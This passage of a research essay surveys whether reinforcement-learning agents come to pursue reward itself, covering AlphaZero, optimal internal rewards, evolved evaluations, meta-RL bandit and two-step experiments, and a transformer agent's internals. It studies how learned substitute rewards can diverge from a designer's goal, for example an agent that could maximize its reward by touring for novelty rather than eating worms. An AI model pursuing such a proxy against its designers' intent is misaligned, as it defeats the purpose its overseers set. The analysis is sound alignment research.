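$$a=\arg\max_{a}\big[Q(s,a)+u(s,a)\big].$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, and $u$ is a bonus for moves it has tried less often. A neural network trained on past games to predict the winner supplies the values. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the actual result instead. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* uses the dictionary definition of optimization, choosing the best option by some criterion, and concludes that AlphaZero optimizes for reward.

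Gwern agrees and treats the network as a cache that saves the search some work. With enough search, the program would reach finished games in every line, and the network's errors would no longer matter. Go programs of this type also give up territory to make a win safer when ahead and take big risks when behind, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

Turner disagrees, arguing that training an evaluator on reward and then searching with it doesn't show that the whole system optimizes reward. The system might instead optimize something that used to correlate with reward, "like winning or capturing pieces". Turner would accept that the system optimizes reward if it relied mainly on a search that scored outcomes by the actual reward.

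The amount of search needed is a problem for Gwern's argument from the limit. An empty Go board has 361 points, so there are about 47 million ways to play the first three moves. Early in the game, AlphaZero's search therefore relies almost entirely on learned estimates, and we can infer little about the moves it actually plays from the guarantee that errors disappear with enough search.

But Turner includes winning among the correlates, which shows that much of the disagreement is about words. Gwern counts a program that pursues winning as one that pursues its reward, since the reward is defined by who won. If a learned prediction of the result counts as an estimate of reward, then AlphaZero explicitly pursues reward, because it chooses its moves by that prediction. If "reward" means the number the training program records, as distinct from the win, then Turner's own test can't be applied,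 because no move on a Go board gives AlphaZero one without the other.

How far search corrects the evaluator is an empirical question. One could find positions where the network overrates a capture, allow more search, and see whether the program changes its move. In Go it eventually should, because the rules determine who has won. If an agent lacks exact rules, every value at the end of its search is an estimate based on past experience. The same would be true if a network like the one in *RL²* learned to plan internally. So even a real planner could keep pursuing something that was only correlated with reward in training.

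### Cheap rules and hardwired answers

Gwern's answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target* defends inner reward-maximizers but doesn't claim that selection always moves towards planning. Planning takes much more computation than heuristics, so Gwern says it is often better to have a planner work out what to do and then replace it with a simple rule. This is amortization, in which the planner does the work once and later decisions reuse the result. On the swapped bandit, a line of code that looks at past rewards and decides whether to stay or switch could replace the recurrent network and save millions of operations per decision.

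Chess endgame tables are an extreme case. A program searches backwards from finished games and records the best move in every position with a few pieces left. The finished table plays perfectly, but it is only a list of moves, with no search, concept of chess, or pursuit of reward.

An outer loop can go further and hardwire the behaviour itself. Biologists call a version of this the Baldwin effect: animals first survive by learning a useful behaviour, and evolution then builds it in, so later generations don't have to learn it. Gwern points out that when the right behaviour is always the same, no learner, however efficient, can beat a built-in strategy that needs no data.

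An example makes the proviso exact. Suppose each task lasts 100 steps and has two options, left and right. One gives a point at every step and the other gives nothing. Left is the option that gives points in 999 out of 1,000 tasks.

| Policy | Average reward per task |
|---|---|
| Try an option at random, switch if it pays nothing | 99.5 |
| Always choose left | 99.9 |
| Start with left, switch if it pays nothing | 99.999 |

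The hardwired policy earns more than a learner that starts with no knowledge, but less than one that starts with the usual answer and can still revise it. An outer loop that selects only for reward should keep the ability to learn as long as the tasks differ at all. Here, though, that ability adds only 0.099 points per task. If memory and computation reduce the score by more than that, the best choice is to drop the ability and always go left.

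The objectives of *RL²* and of Oh and colleagues don't penalize computation, so they create no direct pressure of this kind. A designer can create it by adding such a penalty, or by compressing a trained network so that it takes less computation to run. Even without a penalty, a finite training sample of these tasks might contain few or no cases where the right option is rewarded, which would give the update little or no data to separate the last two policies. They would look alike in almost every test drawn from the same tasks, but if the reward moved to the right, one would switch after a single failure while the other stayed on the left for all 100 steps.

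## The case that a good designer gives the agent a different reward

An outer loop can hardwire a behaviour if the right behaviour is always the same. More often, only part of the problem stays the same. An animal can't be born knowing where to find water, because that depends on where it is born, but it will always need water. An outer loop can build that need into the agent's goal, by producing an agent that finds drinking rewarding and learns for itself where to drink. A designer who cares only about performance may therefore do best with an agent that tries to maximize something other than performance.

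### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem. A designer has a learning agent $A$, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function $F$ that scores everything that happens in an agent's lifetime. The agent doesn't learn from $F$. It learns from an internal reward $r$, which the designer picks from a set of candidates $R_A$:

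$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim(A,r,E)}\big[F(h)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the history of one lifetime in environment $E$. The agent tries to collect as much $r$ as it can, and the designer keeps the $r$ whose learners end up with the most fitness. The formula doesn't require $r$ to resemble $F$. The best reward for one agent may also be a poor choice for another.

If the candidate internal rewards include the designer's own measure, the best of them can't do worse than that measure. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that whether it can do better depends on the agent's limits. If an agent could consider every way of responding to every possible history and pick the one with the highest expected score on the designer's measure, no other agent could beat it, so no substitute reward could improve it. Real agents have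 finite memories and short lives, and can look only so many steps ahead. They fall short of the best possible score when they pursue the designer's measure directly, and a different reward may make up some of the loss. Sorg and colleagues conclude that designers should often give limited agents goals that differ from the designers' own.

### The hungry-thirsty experiment

The main example from Singh and colleagues is an agent that lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with some internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary between lifetimes. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, which adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step.

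The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b),$$

which is the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state $s'$. An internal reward here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such sets, and this one produced the most fitness:

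| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers reward by 0.04 per step, although it doesn't directly lower fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness penalized thirst. In the bottom row, thirst raises reward, but the agent is thirsty and not hungry only when thirst happens to return just after a meal.

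The penalty helps because it shortens the delay between an action and its reward. If only eating is rewarded, the agent learns nothing from its first drink. It has to drink by chance, reach the food before thirst returns, and eat. Even then, only the estimated value of eating rises at first, and the estimate for drinking rises slowly over later visits. With a thirst penalty, as soon as the agent drinks, it has some evidence that drinking is good.

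The size of the penalty also matters. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps, so at 0.04 per step it spares the agent about 0.4 in penalties, slightly less than the 0.51 it gains from an ordinary meal. If the penalty were ten times larger, one drink would be worth about eight meals. Singh and colleagues found that some rewards kept agents free of thirst far more often but left them with low fitness, because they didn't eat often enough.

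Some of the improvement had nothing to do with water. Agents that got zero reward on every step without a meal did very poorly, probably because the estimates in this kind of Q-learning start near zero. If the reward is slightly negative on most steps, tried actions soon look worse than untried ones, so the agent explores. The fair comparison is therefore with a reward that has one value for meals and another for every other step, and the thirst penalty beats that too.

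With unlimited experience, Q-learning converges on the best policy for whatever reward it receives. An agent rewarded only for fitness would therefore learn to drink eventually, and the thirst penalty helps because 75,000 steps isn't long enough for that. In an endless life, the substitute reward could at best match the fitness reward, and it could do worse, since the agent would converge on the best policy for the four numbers in the table rather than for fitness.

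A second experiment separates the two measures more clearly. Two boxes contain food when closed, and the agent has to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, no food appears for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent does in that period can increase its fitness. The best of some 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger slightly less when a box was half-open. Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the foodless half of their lives, so they were ready to eat when food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

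### Evaluations that evolved

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had asked much earlier whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Each agent in their simulated world inherited two neural networks. One chose actions, and the other evaluated the results and trained the first during the agent's life. The experimenters didn't specify what counted as a good result. Populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone.

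But the evaluation network's task was fairly easy. Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined which agents died and which reproduced. Their own agents were in worlds with sixteen states and saw only the binary digits of a state's number. In one of these worlds, each action flips one digit, and a state adds fitness if its number has two 1s and subtracts fitness if it has three or four. An agent cannot tell from the inputs alone which patterns are good for it.

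Some populations still evolved fairly accurate evaluations, but with systematic distortions. The distortions often improved behaviour, for instance by making important features of the world easier to learn or by building in a useful strategy. The evolved evaluations were therefore not just noisy copies of the fitness function. Batali and Grundy also give a reason to expect some built-in evaluation in any animal that learns. Learning requires a way to evaluate whether a change in behaviour was an improvement. If the animal learned that evaluation too, it would need another one to guide the learning, so at least one has to be innate.

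How much an agent gains from inheriting an evaluation also depends on the rest of the agent. *Survival Dynamics Of Neural And Programmatic Policies In Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* reports 4,000 trials in a reimplementation of the 1992 world. Agents with a decision list, a sequence of if-then rules that learning can adjust, survived about 202 steps longer on average than agents with neural policies. Decision-list agents that used learning alone survived about 74 steps longer than neural agents that used both learning and evolution.

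### Limits that a substitute reward can offset

Sorg and colleagues tested the claim about limits more directly, by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. The agent lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are corridors connected only at one end. A worm sits at the closed end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears in one of the other two. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible. If the worm is further away than the agent can plan, every plan the agent considers earns nothing, so it moves at random.

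The candidate rewards added a bonus for novelty:

$$R_I=\beta_E\,\phi_E+\beta_c\Big(1-\frac{1}{c}\Big),$$

where $\phi_E$ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. An agent with a positive $\beta_c$ explores systematically when it can't see a route to the worm. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best two weights separately for each planning depth from zero to nine. At depth zero the agent doesn't plan, so no reward helps. At depth eight or more, it can always plan its way to the worm, and the designer's own reward works as well as any. In between, the best internal reward helped a great deal, and in some cases it was worth at least two extra steps of planning.

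Other experiments removed the limit on planning and gave the agent a faulty picture of its world instead. In one, it could see the worm only when standing on it, and couldn't remember which corridors it had checked. In another, it couldn't distinguish two squares in a dark room. In a third, a fan blew it back from the direct route in a way its model couldn't represent. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

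| Environment | Random moves | Designer's reward | Best internal reward | Best reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

With the designer's reward, the agent in the first row did far worse than one that moved at random. It kept entering the dark room and leaving on the same side, because its model wrongly predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward penalized places where the model's predictions had been poor, so the agent took the long way round. The rewards for the dark room and the fan worked well when swapped, which suggests that they compensated for a weakness of the agent that wasn't limited to one map.

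These results show that good substitutes exist, but are weaker evidence that an outer loop would find them unaided. Sorg and colleagues chose features such as novelty and model error because they expected these to help with the agents' limits, so the search only had to set the weights. They also compared agents given internal rewards with ordinary agents whose other settings they hadn't fully optimized, so better settings might remove some of the difference.

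### Rewards learned by gradient

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) replaced the search over a few numbers with a meta-gradient. They extended their 2018 method, which learned a reward for one task in a single lifetime and optimized the return of each episode. In the 2019 method, a recurrent network with parameters $\eta$ takes as input the agent's entire history, including task rewards, and outputs an intrinsic reward at each step. A policy with randomly initialized weights $\theta$ learns only from this intrinsic reward. The outer loop adjusts $\eta$ with the same kind of meta-gradient as Oh and colleagues' update rule, weighted by the task reward that the agent collects over the rest of its lifetime. Zheng and colleagues could backpropagate through only a short run of updates, so they trained a second network to estimate the later part of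 that reward.

In one test, the agent had 200 episodes to find and exploit an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for its whole life. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return there. Two standard curiosity bonuses kept pushing it to explore after it had nothing left to find. In another test, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B was always bad and C was always good, but the exact values changed from life to life. The learned reward sent the agent to A and C in the first episodes and then to the better one, and penalized B throughout.

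In a third test, which resembles the bandit with swapping arms, objects A and C exchanged values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each exchange, the learned intrinsic reward turned negative for the agent's current best behaviour, even though the task still rewarded it. This made the agent less committed to that behaviour and helped it adapt after the change. Because the exchanges followed a fixed schedule, the reward network may have learned their timing rather than how to detect them.

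It's unclear whether this system counts as pursuing a different reward. The policy never receives the task's reward, but the network that produces the policy's intrinsic reward does. Together they respond to task reward within a lifetime, and Zheng and colleagues note that one can view the pair as a version of *RL²* with its parameters split into two parts. The four numbers in the hungry-thirsty experiment are a clearer case of a substitute reward, because they stay fixed whatever happens to fitness.

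*RL²* scored higher than the learned reward on the same tasks, since its policy was already trained to move around the grid. The learned reward did better when the agent changed. It could still train agents with left and right swapped and up and down swapped, agents with extra diagonal moves, and agents that used Q-learning. *RL²* did poorly with the swapped controls, and there was no clear way to apply it to the other two cases. The reward carried over because it depended on what happened in the world, not on which action caused it.

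More recent work lets the reward itself keep changing. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, addresses the limits that fixed reward functions place on how far agents can adapt when their world changes. The algorithm, RULE, updates rewards through learning and expectation, though the evidence for it comes from a small, simplified ecosystem in simulation. A language model can also write candidate reward functions as code, which developers score by training agents on them. The selection principle is the same, but people can read the code more easily than the weights of a reward network.

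### Slow measures and fast ones

Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats all of this as one case of a general pattern. Many systems have a slow outer measure that is hard to cheat, such as death or bankruptcy, and a fast inner one that gives much more feedback but may be wrong. A company that learned only from whether it went bankrupt would have one bit of information for judging perhaps billions of decisions. Companies therefore watch numbers such as daily users, which eventually have to turn into profits.

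The essay's closest example from machine learning is a population of thirty DeepMind agents that played capture-the-flag. The agents learned within each match from internal rewards for events such as capturing flags. An outer process replaced agents that did badly with copies of better ones, mutating the copies' internal rewards and other settings. This process selected for winning because an agent can score many points while its team loses.

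The slow measure corrects the fast one better when whatever succeeds can be copied accurately. Companies vary and fail, but a successful company can't copy itself reliably, so Gwern doubts that bankruptcy has made the average company much more efficient in fifty years. Developers can copy software exactly, so selection should work better on trained agents. But selection works only while the outer loop is running, so nothing in this arrangement corrects a fast measure that goes wrong afterward.

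Pain is the essay's main biological example. Evolution selects for descendants, and that signal is far too slow to teach an animal to keep its hand out of a fire. Gwern imagines a mind that feels pleasure whenever it follows its best plan, even when running across burning sand to reach water. If the plan is mistaken and there is no water, nothing stops it from running until it is crippled. Pain keeps adding a penalty that the planner can override for a good enough reason but can't switch off.

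Attempts to build artificial pain for people who couldn't feel it give this some support. Researchers made gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger, but patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients turned the device off, did the dangerous thing and turned it back on. This suggests that a substitute reward has to be hard to bypass as well as accurate, though it doesn't show that pain was the only solution open to evolution. Gwern describes painfulness as an outer check on planning, but it is itself a substitute reward that stands in for the number of descendants, and it can continue without doing any good, as in chronic pain.

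### What the agent maximizes

The agents that Singh and colleagues and Sorg and colleagues used do pursue reward explicitly, since they choose actions by estimating future internal reward. But the researchers wrote them that way, and the outer search chose only the reward. The experiments therefore don't show that an outer loop that could design the whole learner would give it a separate internal reward. The comparison with *RL²* suggests that a separate reward is useful when the rest of the agent has to start again, as an animal's brain does in each generation, or when the agent's body or learning algorithm changes. It seems less useful for a network that keeps its weights from task to task.

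Even an agent with a built-in reward may not be a reward-maximizer. Zheng and colleagues trained their policies with a policy gradient, so those policies could consist of habits that the intrinsic reward had reinforced, much like the two-button agent's.

The substitute rewards in these experiments look like Turner's correlates of reward, but they persist for a different reason. A correlate persists because it scores as well as reward itself on the training tasks, so more varied tasks can remove it. They won't necessarily remove a substitute reward, because this learner scores better with the substitute than with the designer's measure. A better learner might, since the advantage disappeared once the worm-eating planner could look eight steps ahead. Eight steps is enough on a nine-square grid, but no agent can plan to the end in Go or in most real work, so even very capable systems could still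 benefit from a substitute.

Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward for each planning depth, so their results don't show what happens when an agent outgrows the reward it was given. The weights for the hidden-worm agent suggest how badly this could go. The search gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. Suppose the agent found a worm that never ran out. Eating at every step would earn it 0.147 per step, because repeating an action earns no novelty bonus. A full tour of the three corridors takes sixteen moves and would earn about 0.93 per step without any food. To maximize its reward, the agent should keep touring and stop for perhaps one bite per lap, even though the outer loop selected that reward only for the number of worms it led agents to eat.

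## Whether agents trained across many tasks act on the rewards they observe

One way to test whether training on many tasks builds an inner learner is to freeze an agent's weights and then move the reward. If training only reinforced what worked, the agent should keep doing what earned reward before, but if it built an inner learner, the agent should follow the reward to its new source. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since 2016, mostly on small problems, and the agents do follow the reward. It's much less clear whether they estimate how much reward each action will bring or use some rule that takes less computation and produces nearly the same behaviour.

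### Learning with frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, had the same idea as Duan and colleagues at about the same time. Their agent for bandits is a small recurrent network with 48 memory units. At each step it receives its last action, the last reward and the step number, and it outputs a probability for each arm. In tasks with something to see, the agent also receives an observation. At the start of each bandit episode, the program draws new payoff probabilities and clears the network's memory, and the network then pulls arms 100 times. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the weights over 20,000 such episodes.

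The experimenters froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new bandits. *RL²* keeps its memory between episodes of the same task, which matters in a maze, where the best strategy is to search during the first episode and go straight to the target in the next.

With its weights frozen, the network of Wang and colleagues lost less reward than the standard hand-designed bandit algorithms UCB and Thompson sampling. It did slightly worse than Gittins indices, which are optimal for this kind of bandit. These results come from the best five of 100 training set-ups, so a typical run would probably do worse.

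Duan and colleagues found a clearer limit. On a bandit with five arms and ten pulls, their network collected 6.7 points on average, as much as any hand-designed method they tried. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, against 463.7 for Gittins indices and 249.6 for random pulls. They then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it matched that method's score. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one the outer loop had found. Even on a bandit, training may not reach the optimum when there are many arms and pulls.

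Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small random worlds with ten states and five actions. Their agent beat the best hand-designed algorithm by about 4% when it had ten episodes in each world, but fell about 3% short when it had a hundred. They think the early advantage came from exploiting sooner, because ten episodes are too few to learn how such a world works.

Wang and colleagues also removed only the reward input, and performance fell to chance on every bandit, including the easiest. The network's success therefore depends on observed reward. This result was to be expected, because a bandit offers no other clue about which arm is good. The same control would be more informative in a task where the agent could also succeed by using other clues.

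### Rewards that move

One of their experiments resembles the swapping bandit. Two arms give rewards with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and $p$ jumps at random moments, often in some episodes and rarely in others. Only the history of rewards indicates which kind of episode it is. The frozen network lost less reward than UCB, Thompson sampling and the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model from psychology that moves its estimate of an arm a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result.

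The researchers then fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule to the network's choices. The rule fitted better when its learning rate could vary between blocks of episodes, and the fitted rate was higher where the payoffs jumped more often. A Bayesian learner would also react faster to failures when the payoffs jump often. The network adjusted to unpredictable jumps while its weights stayed frozen, so it passes the test for the lowest rung of the ladder. The fit doesn't show that the network keeps estimates like the rule's. Adding random lapses to the rule improved the fit further, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the network does something else.

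Another experiment was based on the psychologist Harry Harlow's work with monkeys. Harlow gave them two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. After a lot of practice with different pairs, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn which object to choose in a new pair. Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen, gave a point for the right one and took a point away for the wrong one, then tested the networks on photographs they had never seen. Successful networks guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from then on, wherever the photographs appeared. A preference for particular pictures could not explain this. Even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached top performance for the better of two architectures, and 26% for the other.

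In a third experiment, the agent had to give up reward to get information. Ten arms pay the same amount every time: one pays 5 and nine pay 1. An eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and its payout identifies the arm that pays 5, so a payout of 0.2 means the second arm. The agent has five pulls. On the first pull, the eleventh arm pays the least on average, 0.55 against 1.4 for each of the others. But pulling it first allows four pulls at 5, for an average total of 20.55, while trying the other arms one by one until finding the one that pays 5 gives an average total of 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the arm it identified.

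A habit could also produce this apparently deliberate sacrifice. The eleventh arm was the informative one in every episode, so the network could always pull it first and then use a fixed table that matches payouts to arms. When the eleventh arm's payout reaches the reward input, it indicates which arm to pull next. A payout of 0.1 is therefore as useful as a payout of 1, and the network can play perfectly without treating the larger one as better. The experiment is good evidence that training can reinforce an action for reward that arrives later, but weak evidence that the trained network compares expected rewards.

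### The two-step task

Neuroscientists have a standard test for whether an animal or person chooses in a model-based way. In the version Wang and colleagues used, the agent first picks left or right. Left leads to room A 75% of the time and to room B otherwise, and right does the opposite. One room pays on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and which is which varies between episodes. The revealing cases are those where the agent's choice leads to the less likely room. Suppose the agent has just picked left:

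| Room reached | Reward | Learner that repeats what paid | Learner that uses the room probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (usual) | Yes | Left | Left |
| A (usual) | No | Right | Right |
| B (rare) | Yes | Left | Right |
| B (rare) | No | Right | Left |

Suppose the agent picks left, ends up in B and gets a reward. If both rooms were equally likely to be the good one beforehand, B is now 90% likely to be the good room. Because right is the better way to reach B, picking right on the next trial would have a 66% chance of a reward, compared with 34% for left. A learner that only strengthens rewarded actions would pick left again.

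The network matched the last column, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. Without the reward input, its performance fell to chance. Wang and colleagues concluded that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the algorithm that produced it, and this seems secure. They were more careful about calling the learned procedure model-based, since the pattern has other possible explanations.

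One such explanation is that the agent picks left after a reward in A or a failure in B, and picks right otherwise. This rule reproduces the last column exactly, though it has no model of the rooms, estimates no rewards and uses only the last trial. It would also score well, because the last trial identifies the good room 90% of the time. The rule earns 0.66 points per trial, compared with 0.70 for an agent that always knew the good room. The outer loop would still favour a network that combined evidence from several trials, but the choice pattern alone doesn't show whether it found one. The two-step result is therefore another case in which the agent's behaviour responds to reward, but it doesn't establish that the agent explicitly pursues reward.

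### Units that track value

Recordings from inside the network come closer to the second rung. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) proposed that the brain has a similar arrangement, in which the dopamine system slowly adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then carries out a second, faster kind of learning. They trained their network on a task that monkeys had done, choosing between two targets whose chances of giving juice changed from time to time. Units in the network tracked the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the current value of the choices. Other researchers had found neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex that tracked the same things.

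Another of the 2018 simulations used a bandit that alternated between stable and volatile periods. About 37% of the network's units tracked the volatility, and the network learned faster when volatility was high. Its learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 the outer loop had used to adjust the weights. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked volatility most closely, the network learned more slowly. This shows that the network uses the signal, which the correlation alone could not show.

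The training method makes it harder to treat units that track value as evidence of explicit reward pursuit. The outer loop was an actor-critic algorithm, which gives the network one output that sets the action probabilities and another that predicts future reward. Training uses the prediction much as REINFORCE uses its baseline, and deleting the prediction output after training would not change the agent's actions. Both outputs draw on the same recurrent units, so training would have put information about value into those units even if the action output made no use of it.

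The suppression experiment is the right kind of test for the second rung, but it altered a signal of how fast payoffs change rather than how much reward an action will bring.

Experiments on mice support the idea of two learning processes. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori and colleagues trained mice over many sessions on a task in which the better option periodically reversed. The mice needed changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, to improve across sessions. Once expert, they could still adjust from trial to trial without such changes. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites this as further evidence for the theory and attributes the faster, trial-to-trial learning to the region's ongoing activity.

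The region also carried strong value signals after training, and switching it off impaired the mice's choices, so the value signals are a plausible cause of the behaviour. But switching off the region also stops everything else it does, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the value signals.

### How close the match with the ideal agent is

Another approach is to compare a trained network with an agent whose algorithm is known exactly. Mikulik and colleagues chose ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal strategy. They trained ten networks on each task and compared them with the optimal agent over episodes of 20 steps. On the bandits, the networks earned almost exactly as much as the optimal agent. Networks trained from different random starting points behaved differently early in training but converged on nearly the same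 strategy.

To compare the agents internally, Mikulik and colleagues treated both as machines that move from one memory state to another. In a two-armed bandit where each pull either gives a reward or doesn't, the ideal agent only has to remember four counts, the number of rewarded and unrewarded pulls for each arm. The researchers trained a separate small network to translate the trained agent's memory states into the ideal agent's states. From these translated states, the ideal agent made nearly the same choices as the trained agent. When they translated the ideal agent's states into the trained agent's memory, the outputs often didn't match well.

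The mismatch probably arises because the trained network stores more information than it needs. If it keeps track of the order of the results as well as the totals, several network states correspond to a single ideal state, so no translation from the ideal state can give the right network state every time.

The match in memory states on bandit tasks is also limited evidence, because even untrained networks had memory states that translated well into the ideal agent's counts. A random recurrent network tends to end up in a different state after each history, and a flexible translator can calculate the counts from that state. The evidence that training built something like the ideal agent therefore comes mostly from the match in choices.

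It also does not reach the second rung. The ideal agent turns each arm's counts into a Gittins index, which values the arm by its likely payoffs, including the benefit of learning more about it, and then picks the arm with the higher index. An agent that did this would be pursuing reward explicitly. Mikulik and colleagues compared the memory states used in this calculation and the resulting choices, so a network could pass both comparisons without computing anything like an index.

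In *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) propose that the network's memory is a belief about which task it is in. To test this, they trained a second kind of agent, clearing its memory after every episode and giving it the task's identity from the second episode on. They argued that if this agent behaved like a normal recurrent agent, the normal agent must be using its memory to carry a belief about the task.

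The comparison covered two problems. The first was a two-armed bandit with ten pulls, in which one arm always gave a point and the other never did. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then always chose the rewarding arm, averaging 9.5 points. In the second problem, the goal was at the left or right end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second.

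Alver and Precup consider this enough to confirm their hypothesis, but the test seems too easy. There are only two possible tasks, and the first episode always reveals which one it is. An agent with no beliefs about tasks would also earn 9.5 points on their bandit if it repeated a rewarded pull and switched after a failure. The belief account does explain some other findings, such as these agents' poor performance when rewards are sparse, since an agent that rarely sees a reward has little evidence of which task it is in.

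They also use it to explain the two-step result, because exact Bayesian updating requires a model of how the task works. The rule that remembers one trial shows that a network doesn't need exact updating to do well on that task. Even a true belief about the task isn't an estimate of reward. A network in the corridor could go directly from "the goal is on the left" to walking left.

### What a transformer stores

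*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) gives the most detailed look inside a trained agent. It studies a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with only three layers. The network receives a list of past experiences in one environment, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. It then chooses an action based on the agent's current state. The network keeps a separate entry for each experience and draws information from these entries using a mechanism called attention.

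Fang and Rajan trained this transformer to predict the best action, which they had worked out for each training environment, rather than to maximize reward. Their results show what a network can learn to do with observed rewards, but are only indirect evidence about what an outer loop that scores networks by reward would produce.

One set of environments used a five-by-five grid with a reward in one square, and the other used branching mazes. Each new environment had unfamiliar state labels and a new reward location. In the grid, the transformer did nearly as well as possible once its list contained a single reward. Even when the list showed only a roundabout route to the reward, the transformer took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices, and often passed through squares that weren't in the list.

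Fang and Rajan gave the same experiences to two Q-learning agents and trained them repeatedly until they stopped improving. Both did clearly worse than the transformer. In the mazes, the gap depended on where the agent started. If the starting point had appeared in the list of experiences before the agent reached a reward, a simple Q-learning agent did about as well as the transformer. If it had appeared only after the last reward, Q-learning fell behind, because it passes value back along moves the agent has made, and the agent had only walked away from the reward. The transformer had learned from other mazes that moves can be undone. Only the transformer had trained on many similar environments, so the comparison reflects the benefit of that training more than the quality of the algorithms.

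Fang and Rajan tested whether the transformer estimates value by trying to decode the expected future reward of the current state from the network's internal activity. In the grid this worked well, but it worked better when they redefined value by straight-line distance to the goal, even though the agent can only move along rows and columns. This suggests that the network represents a map rather than expected reward. In the mazes, they could decode value only within two or three steps of the reward, which isn't enough to guide an agent from the far end.

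Fang and Rajan also looked for planning. A planner that works out its route when it acts needs information about the places along the way. The entries that influenced the transformer's choice were mostly near its current state or the goal. It still chose correctly when, at the moment of choice, they blocked its access to entries about the places in between.

They infer that, in the grid, the network joins neighbouring experiences into a map, calculates the direction from the current square to the goal, and then moves that way. The position and the direction can both be read from the second layer, and blocking that layer's access to entries near the current square or the goal made the network's choices worse.

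The maze algorithm is different. The test maze has 127 states, and in all but six the best move is to go back towards the root or stay at the reward. The six exceptions are on the path from the root to the reward, where the agent has to turn left or right. The transformer appears to work backwards from the reward through its stored experiences and mark those on this path. When it has to act, it takes the turn indicated by any marked experiences of its current state, and if there are none, it goes back towards the root. Its choices stayed the same when the researchers let the last layer use only marked experiences of the current state, and got worse when the layer could use only unmarked experiences.

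Fang and Rajan conclude that the transformer uses neither standard model-free learning nor model-based planning. There is good evidence that it doesn't plan a route when it chooses. But some planning algorithms work backwards from a reward through known connections, and the transformer seems to do this earlier, while it processes its memories and before it has received the current state. It then seems to store the results. Whether this counts as planning depends on whether the term includes work done in advance.

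This agent is reward-responsive, since the reward in the list determines where it goes. Most of the evidence is against explicit reward pursuit. Reward seems to mark a place on the map, and the network then finds its way there. But each environment had only one reward, so the network never had to compare amounts. A network trained on grids with a small reward nearby and a large one further away might need something closer to an estimate of value.

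### Value learning in context

Transformers can estimate value in context, at least in principle. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a standard way to predict future reward. Let $x_j$ describe the $j$-th state an agent visits, and let the predicted value of that state be $x_j^\top w$, where $w$ is a list of weights. For a record of $n$ steps, one round of TD learning changes the weights to

$$w_{k+1}=w_k+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\Big(R_{j+1}+\gamma\,x_{j+1}^\top w_k-x_j^\top w_k\Big)x_j.$$

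The term in brackets compares the current prediction with the reward that followed plus the discounted prediction for the next state. If the agent did better than predicted, the prediction rises.

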